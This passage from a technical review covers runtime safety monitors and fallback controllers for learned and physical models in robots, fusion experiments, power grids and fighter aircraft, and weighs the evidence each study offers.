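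While the car coasts, the residual is zero on either road, so the check can't detect the slippery surface until the car brakes hard. Even then, worn brakes, a wet road and a faulty speedometer can all produce the same large residual, although the car should respond differently to each.

Engineers have used residual analysis and related statistical tests for decades. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) write that these methods are easy to interpret and require little computation. They add that the methods assume independent noise, stable conditions and an accurate dynamics model, and that these assumptions often fail in robotics.

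### Deriving the check from a proof

A threshold based on noise shows when a reading is unusual, but not whether a safety proof still applies. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the runtime checks from the proof itself. Their example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The controller chooses the net inflow f, can drain at most 1 litre per second, and acts again within ε seconds. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f. The tank then never overflows if the controller always chooses

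−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

For a 100-litre tank with ε = 1 second, the proof leads to two kinds of check:

- *Is the action allowed?* At 99.5 litres, f may be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor blocks the request and starts a fallback action, such as draining the tank.
- *Did the plant respond as the model allows?* If the tank holds 60 litres and f is 0.5, it should hold 60.5 litres one second later. A reading of 60.7 is far below the limit, but the model cannot produce it. A valve may be stuck, and the proof no longer covers this tank.

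ModelPlex generates such conditions automatically, with a proof that they are correct. Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that justifying a model ultimately requires measurements, because an engineer who justifies it with another model must then justify that one too. ModelPlex does most of the proof in advance, and sensors confirm the few remaining facts during each run.

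Platzer also gives an example of a correct proof about an unrealistic model. The model describes a ball that loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball dropped from 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s and leaves the ground more slowly, so it fails the check at the first bounce. The proof doesn't apply to the real ball, but that ball won't rise above its starting height either, so checks of this kind can raise an alarm over a harmless difference. Sensor noise would also violate an exact equation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to plants whose state sensors can only partly measure.

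The fallback action needs its own safety guarantee, which Mitsch and Platzer provide only when there is a limit on how far the plant can deviate from the model. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the commanded one by at most 0.2 litres per second. At 99.5 litres, the controller may then command an inflow of at most 0.3 litres per second, and draining at full rate will still lower the level by at least 0.8 litres per second. But if a burst pipe adds 2 litres per second, draining at 1 litre per second can't prevent an overflow. Without a limit on the deviation, the monitor still detects it at the next measurement, but the response is only a best effort.

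### Prediction errors in a latent safety filter

ModelPlex needs equations and variables with a physical meaning. Latent world models have neither, but a computer can check their predictions against the next image. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal use the prediction errors to make a latent safety filter more cautious while the robot is working.

At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state ẑ. The encoder then computes a latent state z from the new image and the prediction, so z and ẑ aren't fully independent. The *latent prediction error* is the distance between them, e = ‖z − ẑ‖. The filter compares e with a threshold q based on past errors.

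The threshold comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes its threshold before the robot starts. The adaptive version chooses q so that a share α_t of the past errors exceeds it, and changes that share after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the share of steps on which the designer accepts an error above q, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With these values, an error above q lowers α_t by 0.04, which raises q, and any other step raises α_t by 0.01. The changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds q. If α_t starts at 0.2 and five errors in a row exceed q, α_t falls to zero and q becomes infinite.

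The filter builds an *uncertainty set* of all latent states within a distance q of the next predicted state. Conformal prediction on recorded trajectories sets a cap, q_max, on this distance so that the set can't grow without limit. The filter then finds the state in the set with the lowest recoverable margin V. If this margin is above a small threshold, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

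In the car example, suppose the model predicts that the car will be 28 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so V is 28 − 25 = 3 m. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to 1 m and 1 m/s, the worst state in the set is 27 m from the wall at 21 m/s. V is −0.6 m there, so the filter starts to brake. If recent predictions had been accurate, the set would be small and the car could continue.

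### A slippery region, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three other filters failed to respond in time, and the car collided:

- The original latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues doesn't adapt while it runs.
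- UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, saw hardly any change in disagreement when the car entered the region. The networks agreed on the same wrong prediction.
- ACoFi, which monitors errors in the learned safety value, measured an error of zero for several steps after the speed changed.

The latent prediction error rose sharply on entry. The new filter's uncertainty set grew, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle. This one scenario illustrates how the other signals can fail but doesn't show how often they do.

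In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal ran the test with the ordinary errors of a trained world model, and then with two added mismatches. They changed the time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and gave the model images that were two or four steps old. With ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Under the added mismatches, it had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe often classified the scene as unfamiliar and called its backup policy repeatedly until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished, because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

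The choice of filter depends on the consequences of a failure. Cao and Bansal point out that toppling a vase is irreversible, while an unfinished run leaves everything intact. By that standard, UNISafe's result is better than its success rate suggests, at least for an arm that can safely stand still.

The hardware trials used a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of the four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A failed recording counted as rescued if the filter kept the tomato from landing outside the bin.

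| Condition | Rescues of failed recordings |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as the training data | All four filters rescued many |
| Tomato jerked out of the pan | The new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, the other two very few |
| Images ten steps old, about 0.7 seconds | The new filter rescued about twice as many as the best of the others |

Stale images are a sensing fault and don't change the robot's dynamics. The latent prediction error still rose, because it measures any disagreement between prediction and observation. It also jumped when the tomato bounced in the pan while the arm was grasping it, which was not a fault. As in the Jenga trials, the replayed recordings didn't react to interventions, and Cao and Bansal suspect this is why UNISafe avoided the stalling seen in simulation.

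The search for the worst state raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step. This fits within the 67 milliseconds available to an arm that acts 15 times a second, but it might be too slow for a machine that acts more often.

### What the adaptation cannot guarantee

The filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction has turned out wrong. If an arm drifts slowly towards a vase, the filter may be able to adjust after several wrong predictions before the vase tips. But if hard braking is the first sign that a road is slippery, the car may not have enough distance left to stop.

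The filter also keeps the same function V and only evaluates it at worse states, so it can miss a large error in V when the error in the next state is small. On the slippery road, a tenth of a second of full braking produces an error of 0.2 m/s in speed and 1 cm in position. For the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, errors of that size lower the computed V by about 0.5 m, but the true recoverable margin is 8.3 m lower than the model's because the braking shortfall continues all the way to the wall.

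Cao and Bansal state that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the uncertainty set. With the settings for the tomato trials and a run of 100 steps, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 62% of steps. This bound assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, an assumption that may fail once the backup policy makes movements absent from the calibration data.

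The residual also cannot reveal changes in a variable that the encoder has dropped. For example, the encoder dropped the cart's position, and the cart left its track while its pole moved exactly as predicted.

### Monitoring the safety value

ACoFi (adaptive conformal filtering), introduced in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), applies the same update rule to a different error. It compares the safety value that a network predicts for an action with an updated value computed after the next image arrives, and counts only a drop as an error. When recent drops have been larger than predicted, the filter requires a higher safety value before it lets the task policy act.

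Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi in a simulated driving task with fixed obstacles and movable cubes. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| | Steps judged unsafe | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

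ACoFi cut unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven with little extra use of the backup policy. However, steps are classified as unsafe using the learned value function, and ACoFi adapts the filter because that function makes errors. The table therefore shows that ACoFi avoids states with poor learned values, which may differ from avoiding collisions.

The same dependence explains the failure on the slippery region. The predicted and updated values come from one network, trained on rollouts from one world model. If that network wrongly rates the car's new position as safe, the two values agree and the filter detects no error. Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi with altered speeds and found fewer unsafe steps than with a fixed threshold. But their disturbances were random and left the average speed unchanged, while the slippery region always made the car faster.

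ACoFi's guarantee covers the long-run share of steps on which its lower bound for the next safety value holds. A filter could meet this guarantee over thousands of steps and still fail during the few that are critical to safety. Huriot and colleagues also state that ACoFi does not certify the backup policy.

### Uncertainty against prediction error

Ward and colleagues ranked the warning signals differently. They trained a world model on recordings of successful runs in which a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre. They then compared the latent prediction error with the spread of outcomes that the model predicted. With thresholds set by conformal prediction, the spread identified 95.1% of failures and the prediction error 87.5%. Both correctly passed about 88% of successful runs.

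These percentages are averages over 32 random splits, but the test contained only nine failed recordings, so the gap is less than one recording and too small to settle which signal is better. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation, which would make a single prediction error less informative than the spread.

The type of failure may matter as well. In one of Ward and colleagues' failed runs, the robot started to unplug a connected cable, and the predicted spread rose before it dropped the cable. In the slippery region, the images and actions looked familiar and only their effect had changed. Yet in a separate simulation by Ward and colleagues, reducing an object's friction also raised the spread, possibly because their model uses a history of recent states and could detect the changed motion. A monitor could use both signals,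 but this would produce more false alarms.

Ward and colleagues' monitor detects failures but doesn't intervene. Other detectors similarly learn the latent motion of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its thresholds from successful runs alone and tests them on twenty kinds of failure. Nobody has to cause failures to calibrate the detector, but as with UNISafe's threshold, this method limits only the rate of false alarms. *Foresight* (2026), a detector for long tasks, identifies the delay caused by large world models as a key limitation for robots that must react quickly.

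### The Simplex arrangement

An alarm helps only if a safe controller can take over. In the *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple and trusted controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

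Engineers have to verify only the simple backup controller and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that this work gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they update that controller. These advantages make the arrangement attractive when the main controller is a neural network.

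The decision module must switch to the simple backup controller while the plant is in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the backup can still keep it safe. Which states are recoverable depends on the backup's abilities, so there may be fewer of them than states with positive V. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes essentially the same test as model predictive shielding, which checks whether the plant stays safe if the complex controller runs for one more interval and the backup then takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a rule that takes less computation and shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

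Delays shrink the region further. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, its backup can brake at 6 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor needs 0.3 seconds of data to recognise a fault and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers 12 m before it slows down and another 33.3 m before it stops. The backup can handle a fault that appears at least 45.3 m from the wall, but not one that appears closer, even if the monitor identifies it correctly.

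The module also decides when to return control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the plant is safe and stable. The conditions for returning control should be stricter than those for taking it, to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that a poor description of the recoverable region limits everything else. Conditions computed in advance are fast to check but can be too cautious. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check the controllers' commands during operation, so the backup does not have to be verified in advance and can itself be a neural network.

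### Errors that the backup shares

The latent filters have a weakness here because their backup policies learn from the world model's rollouts. When Cao and Bansal's filter detects an error in the world model, it switches to a backup policy trained in that same model. This worked in many of their tests, probably because moving an arm away from a vase is a sensible response to many different errors. It would be less reliable if the model mispredicted the effect of the backup's own action, for example if the arm no longer retracted as expected.

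Full braking is the car's best response on both dry and slippery roads, but when it must start braking depends on the braking rate the road allows. Even a trusted backup that brakes perfectly can't prevent a crash if the decision module assumes 8 m/s² and activates it 25 m from the wall on a road that allows only 6 m/s². A black-box check that assumes too high a braking rate will also approve commands that lead to a crash. The decision module should therefore use cautious limits from separate tests and, where possible, its own sensors.

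Running the backup on separate hardware removes some shared faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee requires the backup and the decision module to run correctly. *S3A* (2012) moves these two components to a dedicated chip, so malware that takes over the main processor can't disable them. A separate chip doesn't help if both processors use the same wrong equation or the same fogged camera.

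### Plants with no safe stopping state

A stationary car stays clear of a wall without further control, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a robot balancing on two wheels falls over if its motors switch off. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a plant as safe if it remains in an invariant set that satisfies the constraints, like the terminal safe sets of predictive control.

For an aeroplane, such a set could be a holding pattern. A level turn at 100 m/s and a 30-degree bank has a radius of about 1.8 km, so the backup needs a clear circle 3.6 km across and enough room to enter it. Automatic ground-collision avoidance uses a shorter manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. Mehmood and colleagues also applied their architecture to groups of F-16 aircraft. The checks provably prevent collisions in the model, even though the neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

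A backup that must keep the system running depends on more of its equipment than one that shuts it down. To keep an aircraft circling, a backup needs engines, control surfaces, measurements of attitude and speed, and some model of how the aircraft flies. A fault in any of these can disable both the main controller and the backup. Circling is also safe only while the fuel lasts, so the backup plan must include a landing before it runs out.

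## Models that track limits in fusion experiments, power grids and aircraft

On the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego, learned predictors control equipment automatically. Power grid researchers mostly use learned models to choose which possible failures to examine first. F-16 fighters carry software that takes control from the pilot, but it relies on a physical model and a stored map rather than a learned model.

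### Tearing instabilities in a tokamak

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. The field lines wind around the doughnut on nested surfaces. The *safety factor* q of a surface is the number of times a line goes round the long way for each time it goes round the short way. Where q = 2, a line closes on itself after two long circuits, so a small disturbance can reinforce itself. In a *tearing mode*, the field lines break and reconnect, which lets heat and particles escape. *Avoiding plasma instabilities with artificial intelligence* (Kolemen, 2023) calls tearing the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses.

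No instrument measures the distance to this limit. Physicists can calculate a stability parameter from equations, but experiments have not validated it, according to *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instead learn the limit from past *shots*, which are individual runs of the machine.

Earlier, in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), a Princeton-led group trained a neural network to predict the likelihood of tearing and used it to train a controller. The controller adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of the particle beams that heat it. Kolemen and Steiner report in a conference abstract of the same title that the controller kept the predicted likelihood below a threshold. According to GlobalSpec's *Taming tokamak plasma with AI*, the controller could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds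 ahead. Because it learned from the predictor, it could learn to favour conditions that the predictor wrongly rated as stable.

### How PACMAN turns measurements into commands

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a common framework for running such models on DIII-D. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, divide it into four blocks:

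1. The *input block* collects the latest measurements and checks for errors, such as a negative temperature or an old timestamp.
2. The *model block* runs the predictors.
3. The *controller block* converts their outputs into requests for heating, gas or other actions.
4. The *output block* looks for conflicting requests and keeps each one between a fixed minimum and maximum.

The paper describes five experiments, with very different amounts of evidence for each.

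| Experiment | What it adjusts | Time to run the model | Shots described in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning controller for plasma pressure and heat-trapping layers | Particle beams, microwave heating | 0.8 ms | One shown |
| Tearing avoidance | Direction of the microwave beams | 0.6 ms | 11, reported separately by Farre-Kaga and colleagues |
| Prediction of energy bursts from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; another controller uses the forecast | 0.2 ms | No number given |
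| Control of Alfvén eigenmodes, waves that fast particles can drive | Particle beams | 0.65 ms | One mentioned |
| Predictive control of temperature, density and rotation profiles | Particle beams, microwave heating, gas | 15 ms | No number given |

In PACMAN, the profile controller repeats its calculation every 20 milliseconds, the reinforcement learning controller every 50, and the edge-burst predictor every 2. Rothstein and colleagues consider the framework unsuitable for vertical displacement events, in which the plasma can move and disrupt in less than a millisecond.

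The profile controller comes closest to using a world model. Its encoder compresses the measured profiles into about ten numbers whose changes are roughly linear, and an optimiser searches for the best actions within the hardware's limits. The tearing predictor belongs to a separate controller, and controllers in PACMAN can't exchange information, so no component searches over future actions to calculate the recoverable margin V for tearing.

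The output block's limits protect the equipment but don't preserve the plasma's operating margin. They can stop a beam from exceeding its maximum power, yet a permitted power may still cause tearing. Lower-level control programs enforce many of the same limits, so a bad request has to pass more than one check.

If an essential measurement fails, the affected controller issues no command. If two controllers make conflicting requests, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could switch to a planned shutdown as a backup policy.

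### What eleven shots show about tearing avoidance

Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained the tearing predictor on data from 6,050 shots, of which 1,476 contained tearing modes. The model takes the plasma's current profiles, shape and heating, and estimates the probability of tearing within a chosen period.

The controller responds by moving mirrors that aim microwave beams from devices called gyrotrons. When the probability passes 10%, it redirects the first gyrotron's beam from its usual target to the q = 2 surface, and at 20% it redirects a second. The beams drive an electric current there, replacing current whose loss would help the tearing mode grow. A filter smooths the probability so that one noisy reading doesn't move the mirrors.

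Redirecting the beams and changing the plasma takes about 200 milliseconds, so the predictor has to give at least that much warning. At a typical threshold of 20%, it predicted most tearing modes more than 500 milliseconds ahead. In the experiment's first shot, the warning came at 2.3 seconds, about 400 milliseconds before the tearing mode.

| Shots | Conditions | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
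| 199597–199599 | Reference conditions, no avoidance | Tearing | Tearing |
| 199600–199601 | Extra microwave heating | Stable | Stable |
| 199602–199603 | Lower plasma current | Missed the tearing | Tearing |
| 199605–199607 | Reference conditions with active avoidance | Tearing | No tearing mode reported |

Farre-Kaga and colleagues report success in nine of the 11 shots (82%), although their shot-by-shot account omits shot 199604. With so few shots, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%.

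Only three shots support the claim of active avoidance. If avoidance had no effect and three of the six shots under reference conditions were going to tear anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the three without avoidance is 1 in 20. The researchers also ran all the controlled shots last, so some other change during the session could have contributed to the result. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) separately reports renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds in shot 199607, one of the three. Software detected this activity, which may be weaker than the tearing modes that Farre-Kaga and colleagues count, but it makes it less certain that the shot was "tearing-free".

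The two misses occurred in shots where a different instability triggered the tearing mode. Magnetic fluctuation signals could have revealed that instability, but the researchers had excluded them from the predictor's inputs because they had used those signals to label the training data.

The researchers summarise the trade-off between detections and false alarms as an AUROC of 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen case with tearing scores higher than a randomly chosen stable case 85% of the time. They don't state the false-alarm rate at the thresholds used in the experiment. A predictor with this AUROC might, for example, detect 80% of tearing modes and raise false alarms in 27% of stable shots. About a quarter of the shots in the database contained tearing, so roughly half of this predictor's alarms would be false. On DIII-D, a false alarm redirects some heating, which may reduce the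 plasma's performance but doesn't end the shot.

Other developers have tested learned controllers on DIII-D. The company Next Step Fusion used a simulator to train a controller for the magnetic coils and told NS Energy that the controller had kept the plasma stable in nine discharges. Its chief executive declined to claim an improvement over existing controllers before peer review.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

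Under the *N−1 rule*, a power grid must stay within its limits after losing any one major component, such as a line, transformer or generator. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the preventive version, the grid must survive each loss without adjustment. In the corrective version, the operator needs a plan for each loss and enough time to carry it out.

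A computer checks a loss by solving the *power flow* equations for the voltages and currents that would follow. According to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the US grid operator MISO examines more than 10,000 possible losses every five minutes. *EPIGRIDS* (2026) lists 132,788 single losses for a synthetic version of the grid in the eastern United States. These form about 8.8 billion possible pairs, too many to solve one by one.

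A learned *surrogate* is a network that estimates the solution directly. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) claims that surrogates could make an overnight study run in nearly real time. The size of the speedup depends on which solver the surrogate is compared with. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) reports that a conventional solver without machine learning ran 14 to 18 times faster than pandapower, a common open-source program. On a grid with 9,241 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, it took 6.8 milliseconds to analyze each equipment loss, or 68 seconds of processor time for 10,000. These figures also come from the solver's developers. If they hold, a surrogate 100 times faster than pandapower would be at most about seven times faster than this solver.

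### Accuracy and missed violations

*PowerGNN* (2025) reports that its predictions agreed with the reference calculation on 93.7% of security violations, compared with 62.8% for an ordinary neural network. These figures don't separate false alarms from missed violations, and missed violations matter more for safety. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports *recall*, the share of real violations that the model detects. Recall was 98% for voltages that were too high or too low, even after three simultaneous outages on test grids with up to 300 buses, so the model still missed about one violation in 50.

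A model's accuracy can fall sharply outside its training conditions. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM, three large models trained on many grids. They compared each with the *DC approximation*, a simplified linear calculation that a useful model should beat.

The training data for all three models covered total loads up to about 1.25 times normal at most. Jolotia and Pareek raised the load on a 118-bus grid towards the point where the power flow equations no longer have a solution, roughly 2.5 to 3.4 times normal. A version of GENCO trained further on that grid tracked the voltage closely within its training range. Beyond that range, the predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage, so the model overstated the margin as the grid approached collapse. At the limit, its voltage error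 was 100 to 1,000 times as large as within the training range.

LUMINA failed because its inputs don't include the electrical properties of the lines. Its predictions stayed the same when the researchers made 12 lines longer. At the original length, its error in estimating generator output was one-fifth that of the DC approximation, but at six times that length, its error was 1.8 times as large as the approximation's. Its power-balance error, which an operator can check without knowing the right answer, stayed constant and so gave no warning. GridSFM includes line properties and handled this change better. But it still produced generator settings when the load was 10% above the highest level for which acceptable settings existed.

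The reference calculation can be wrong too. *Unifying Power Flow and Electromagnetic Transient Modeling* (2026) compared ordinary power flow with a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid that had many solar, wind or battery sources. Power flow showed fewer overloaded lines because it has one generator make up any shortage. A surrogate trained on those results could reproduce them exactly and still miss the same overloads.

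### Screening with a check

Most proposed systems use the surrogate to shorten the list of losses, then solve the remaining cases in full. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses a learned screen to pick the losses most likely to affect the grid's operating plan. A full security analysis then checks the plan and adds any losses the screen missed. In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026), the operator sets an acceptable probability of missing the severe cases, and a lower probability requires more full calculations.

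Skipping the cases that a screen classifies as safe can be dangerous when the screen is wrong. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) tested a conventional linear screen, not a learned one, on a 1,354-bus grid under stress. Of the single-component losses that the screen classified as safe, 33.5% would have overloaded a line. Adding a 10% safety buffer made no difference. A threshold calibrated on past data did worse, at 67.1%, because the grid no longer resembled those data.

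Manoharan's remedy is to solve a random sample of the losses in full each time the operating point changes. The program uses the sample to estimate how often the screen is wrong under present conditions, and a statistical test then sets the highest score at which it may skip a loss. If the sample contains no violations, it must include at least 15 losses to show with 90% confidence that no more than 15% of the skipped losses would cause an overload. The program tries several sample sizes, which raises this minimum to 27. A poor screen makes the method slower but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

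On the 1,354-bus grid, the method solved 47% of the losses in full and skipped about 930. About ten of the skipped losses, or around 1%, would have caused an overload. That is well below the permitted 15%, but the N−1 rule permits none. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a supplement where policy requires a check of every loss. The guarantee covers only overloaded lines, not voltage problems, which caused the Iberian blackout.

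No learned surrogate in these studies operates a grid without a person. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) criticises earlier work on surrogates for pursuing a better numerical fit while overlooking what engineers need in practice. The US government is also funding AI tools for grids, intended partly to "support operators in real time", according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The relays that disconnect overloaded or faulty equipment provide protection independent of the surrogate's predictions, because they respond to local measurements.

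### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The system combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

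The time left before the last safe recovery depends on how much height this manoeuvre would use. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle γ and speed v towards flat ground. If rolling upright takes t seconds and the aircraft then pulls up with a constant acceleration a across its path, it loses about

v t sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, with one second to roll and an acceleration of four times gravity, it loses 125 m during the roll and 213 m during the pull-up. With a buffer of 50 m, the recovery must begin 388 m above the ground. At 1,000 m, the aircraft has 612 m to spare and is descending at 125 m/s, so the software could wait 4.9 seconds. If the aircraft can manage only twice the acceleration of gravity, the time falls to 3.2 seconds. (These numbers are illustrative, and over hills the software has to compare the whole recovery path with the terrain.)

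This calculation can understate V, as can a barrier function based on a fixed backup manoeuvre. For example, an aircraft that would crash if it pulled straight up might survive by turning along a valley.

Waiting until nearly the last moment reduces unnecessary activations, called nuisances. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisances above the recovery itself. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would lose trust in a system that interrupted them. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the older, warning-only system usually warned late and also gave false calls to pull up. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the automatic system's predicted paths, recoveries and height buffers since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations with fewer nuisances.

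### The record of saves and the remaining gaps

The official counts differ, partly because they cover different dates and aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s by April 2022.

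Some of these saves are unusually clear evidence because the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered alone. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada on separate flights about six months apart, and the software recovered both aircraft. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports a similar case involving a trainee from an allied country. The evidence is weaker when the pilot was disoriented but conscious and might still have noticed the ground in time.

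The counts don't include nuisance activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but this figure is an estimate rather than a measured result.

A stored map won't show an obstacle built after the survey, and an error in the map or the measured position makes the calculated margin wrong. The predicted pull-up requires enough airspeed and a working aircraft, so an engine failure or damaged wing could make it impossible. Terrain avoidance does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

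### Which predictions lead directly to action

| | Tearing avoidance on DIII-D | Learned grid screening | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the prediction | Past plasma shots | Solved power flow cases | Flight dynamics and a terrain map |
| Time available | Fractions of a second | Minutes | Seconds |
| Who or what acts | Controller | Operator, after full calculations | Flight control software |
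| Cost of a false alarm | Redirected heating | Another calculation | Interrupted flight and lost trust |

All three systems evaluate at most a few responses instead of searching for the best one. The tearing controller redirects microwave beams, Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre, and a preventive grid study assumes no response. Limiting the responses makes the calculations fast enough, but it can exclude a better way to recover.

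The learned model acts directly only on the DIII-D research tokamak, where there is too little time to ask a person, a wrong command has limited consequences, and operators can repeat a failed shot. Grid operators have minutes, which is enough time to check a surrogate's suggestions with full power flow calculations, and an error could cut off power to millions of customers. Auto GCAS must act too quickly for a human check and cannot risk repeated failures, and its designers used a physical model whose terms engineers can test separately in flight.

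Checking each proposed action could eventually allow a learned controller to do more on power grids. Manoharan argues that no operator will hand over control without evidence that the controller's actions respect the N−1 rule, and designed the random sampling to help provide that evidence. In a test with an economic controller that ignored the rule, the share of losses that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Sampling kept that share to 4.3% among the losses it skipped, but required solving 84% of all cases in full. The controller used conventional optimisation, and Manoharan leaves a test with a learned one to future work.
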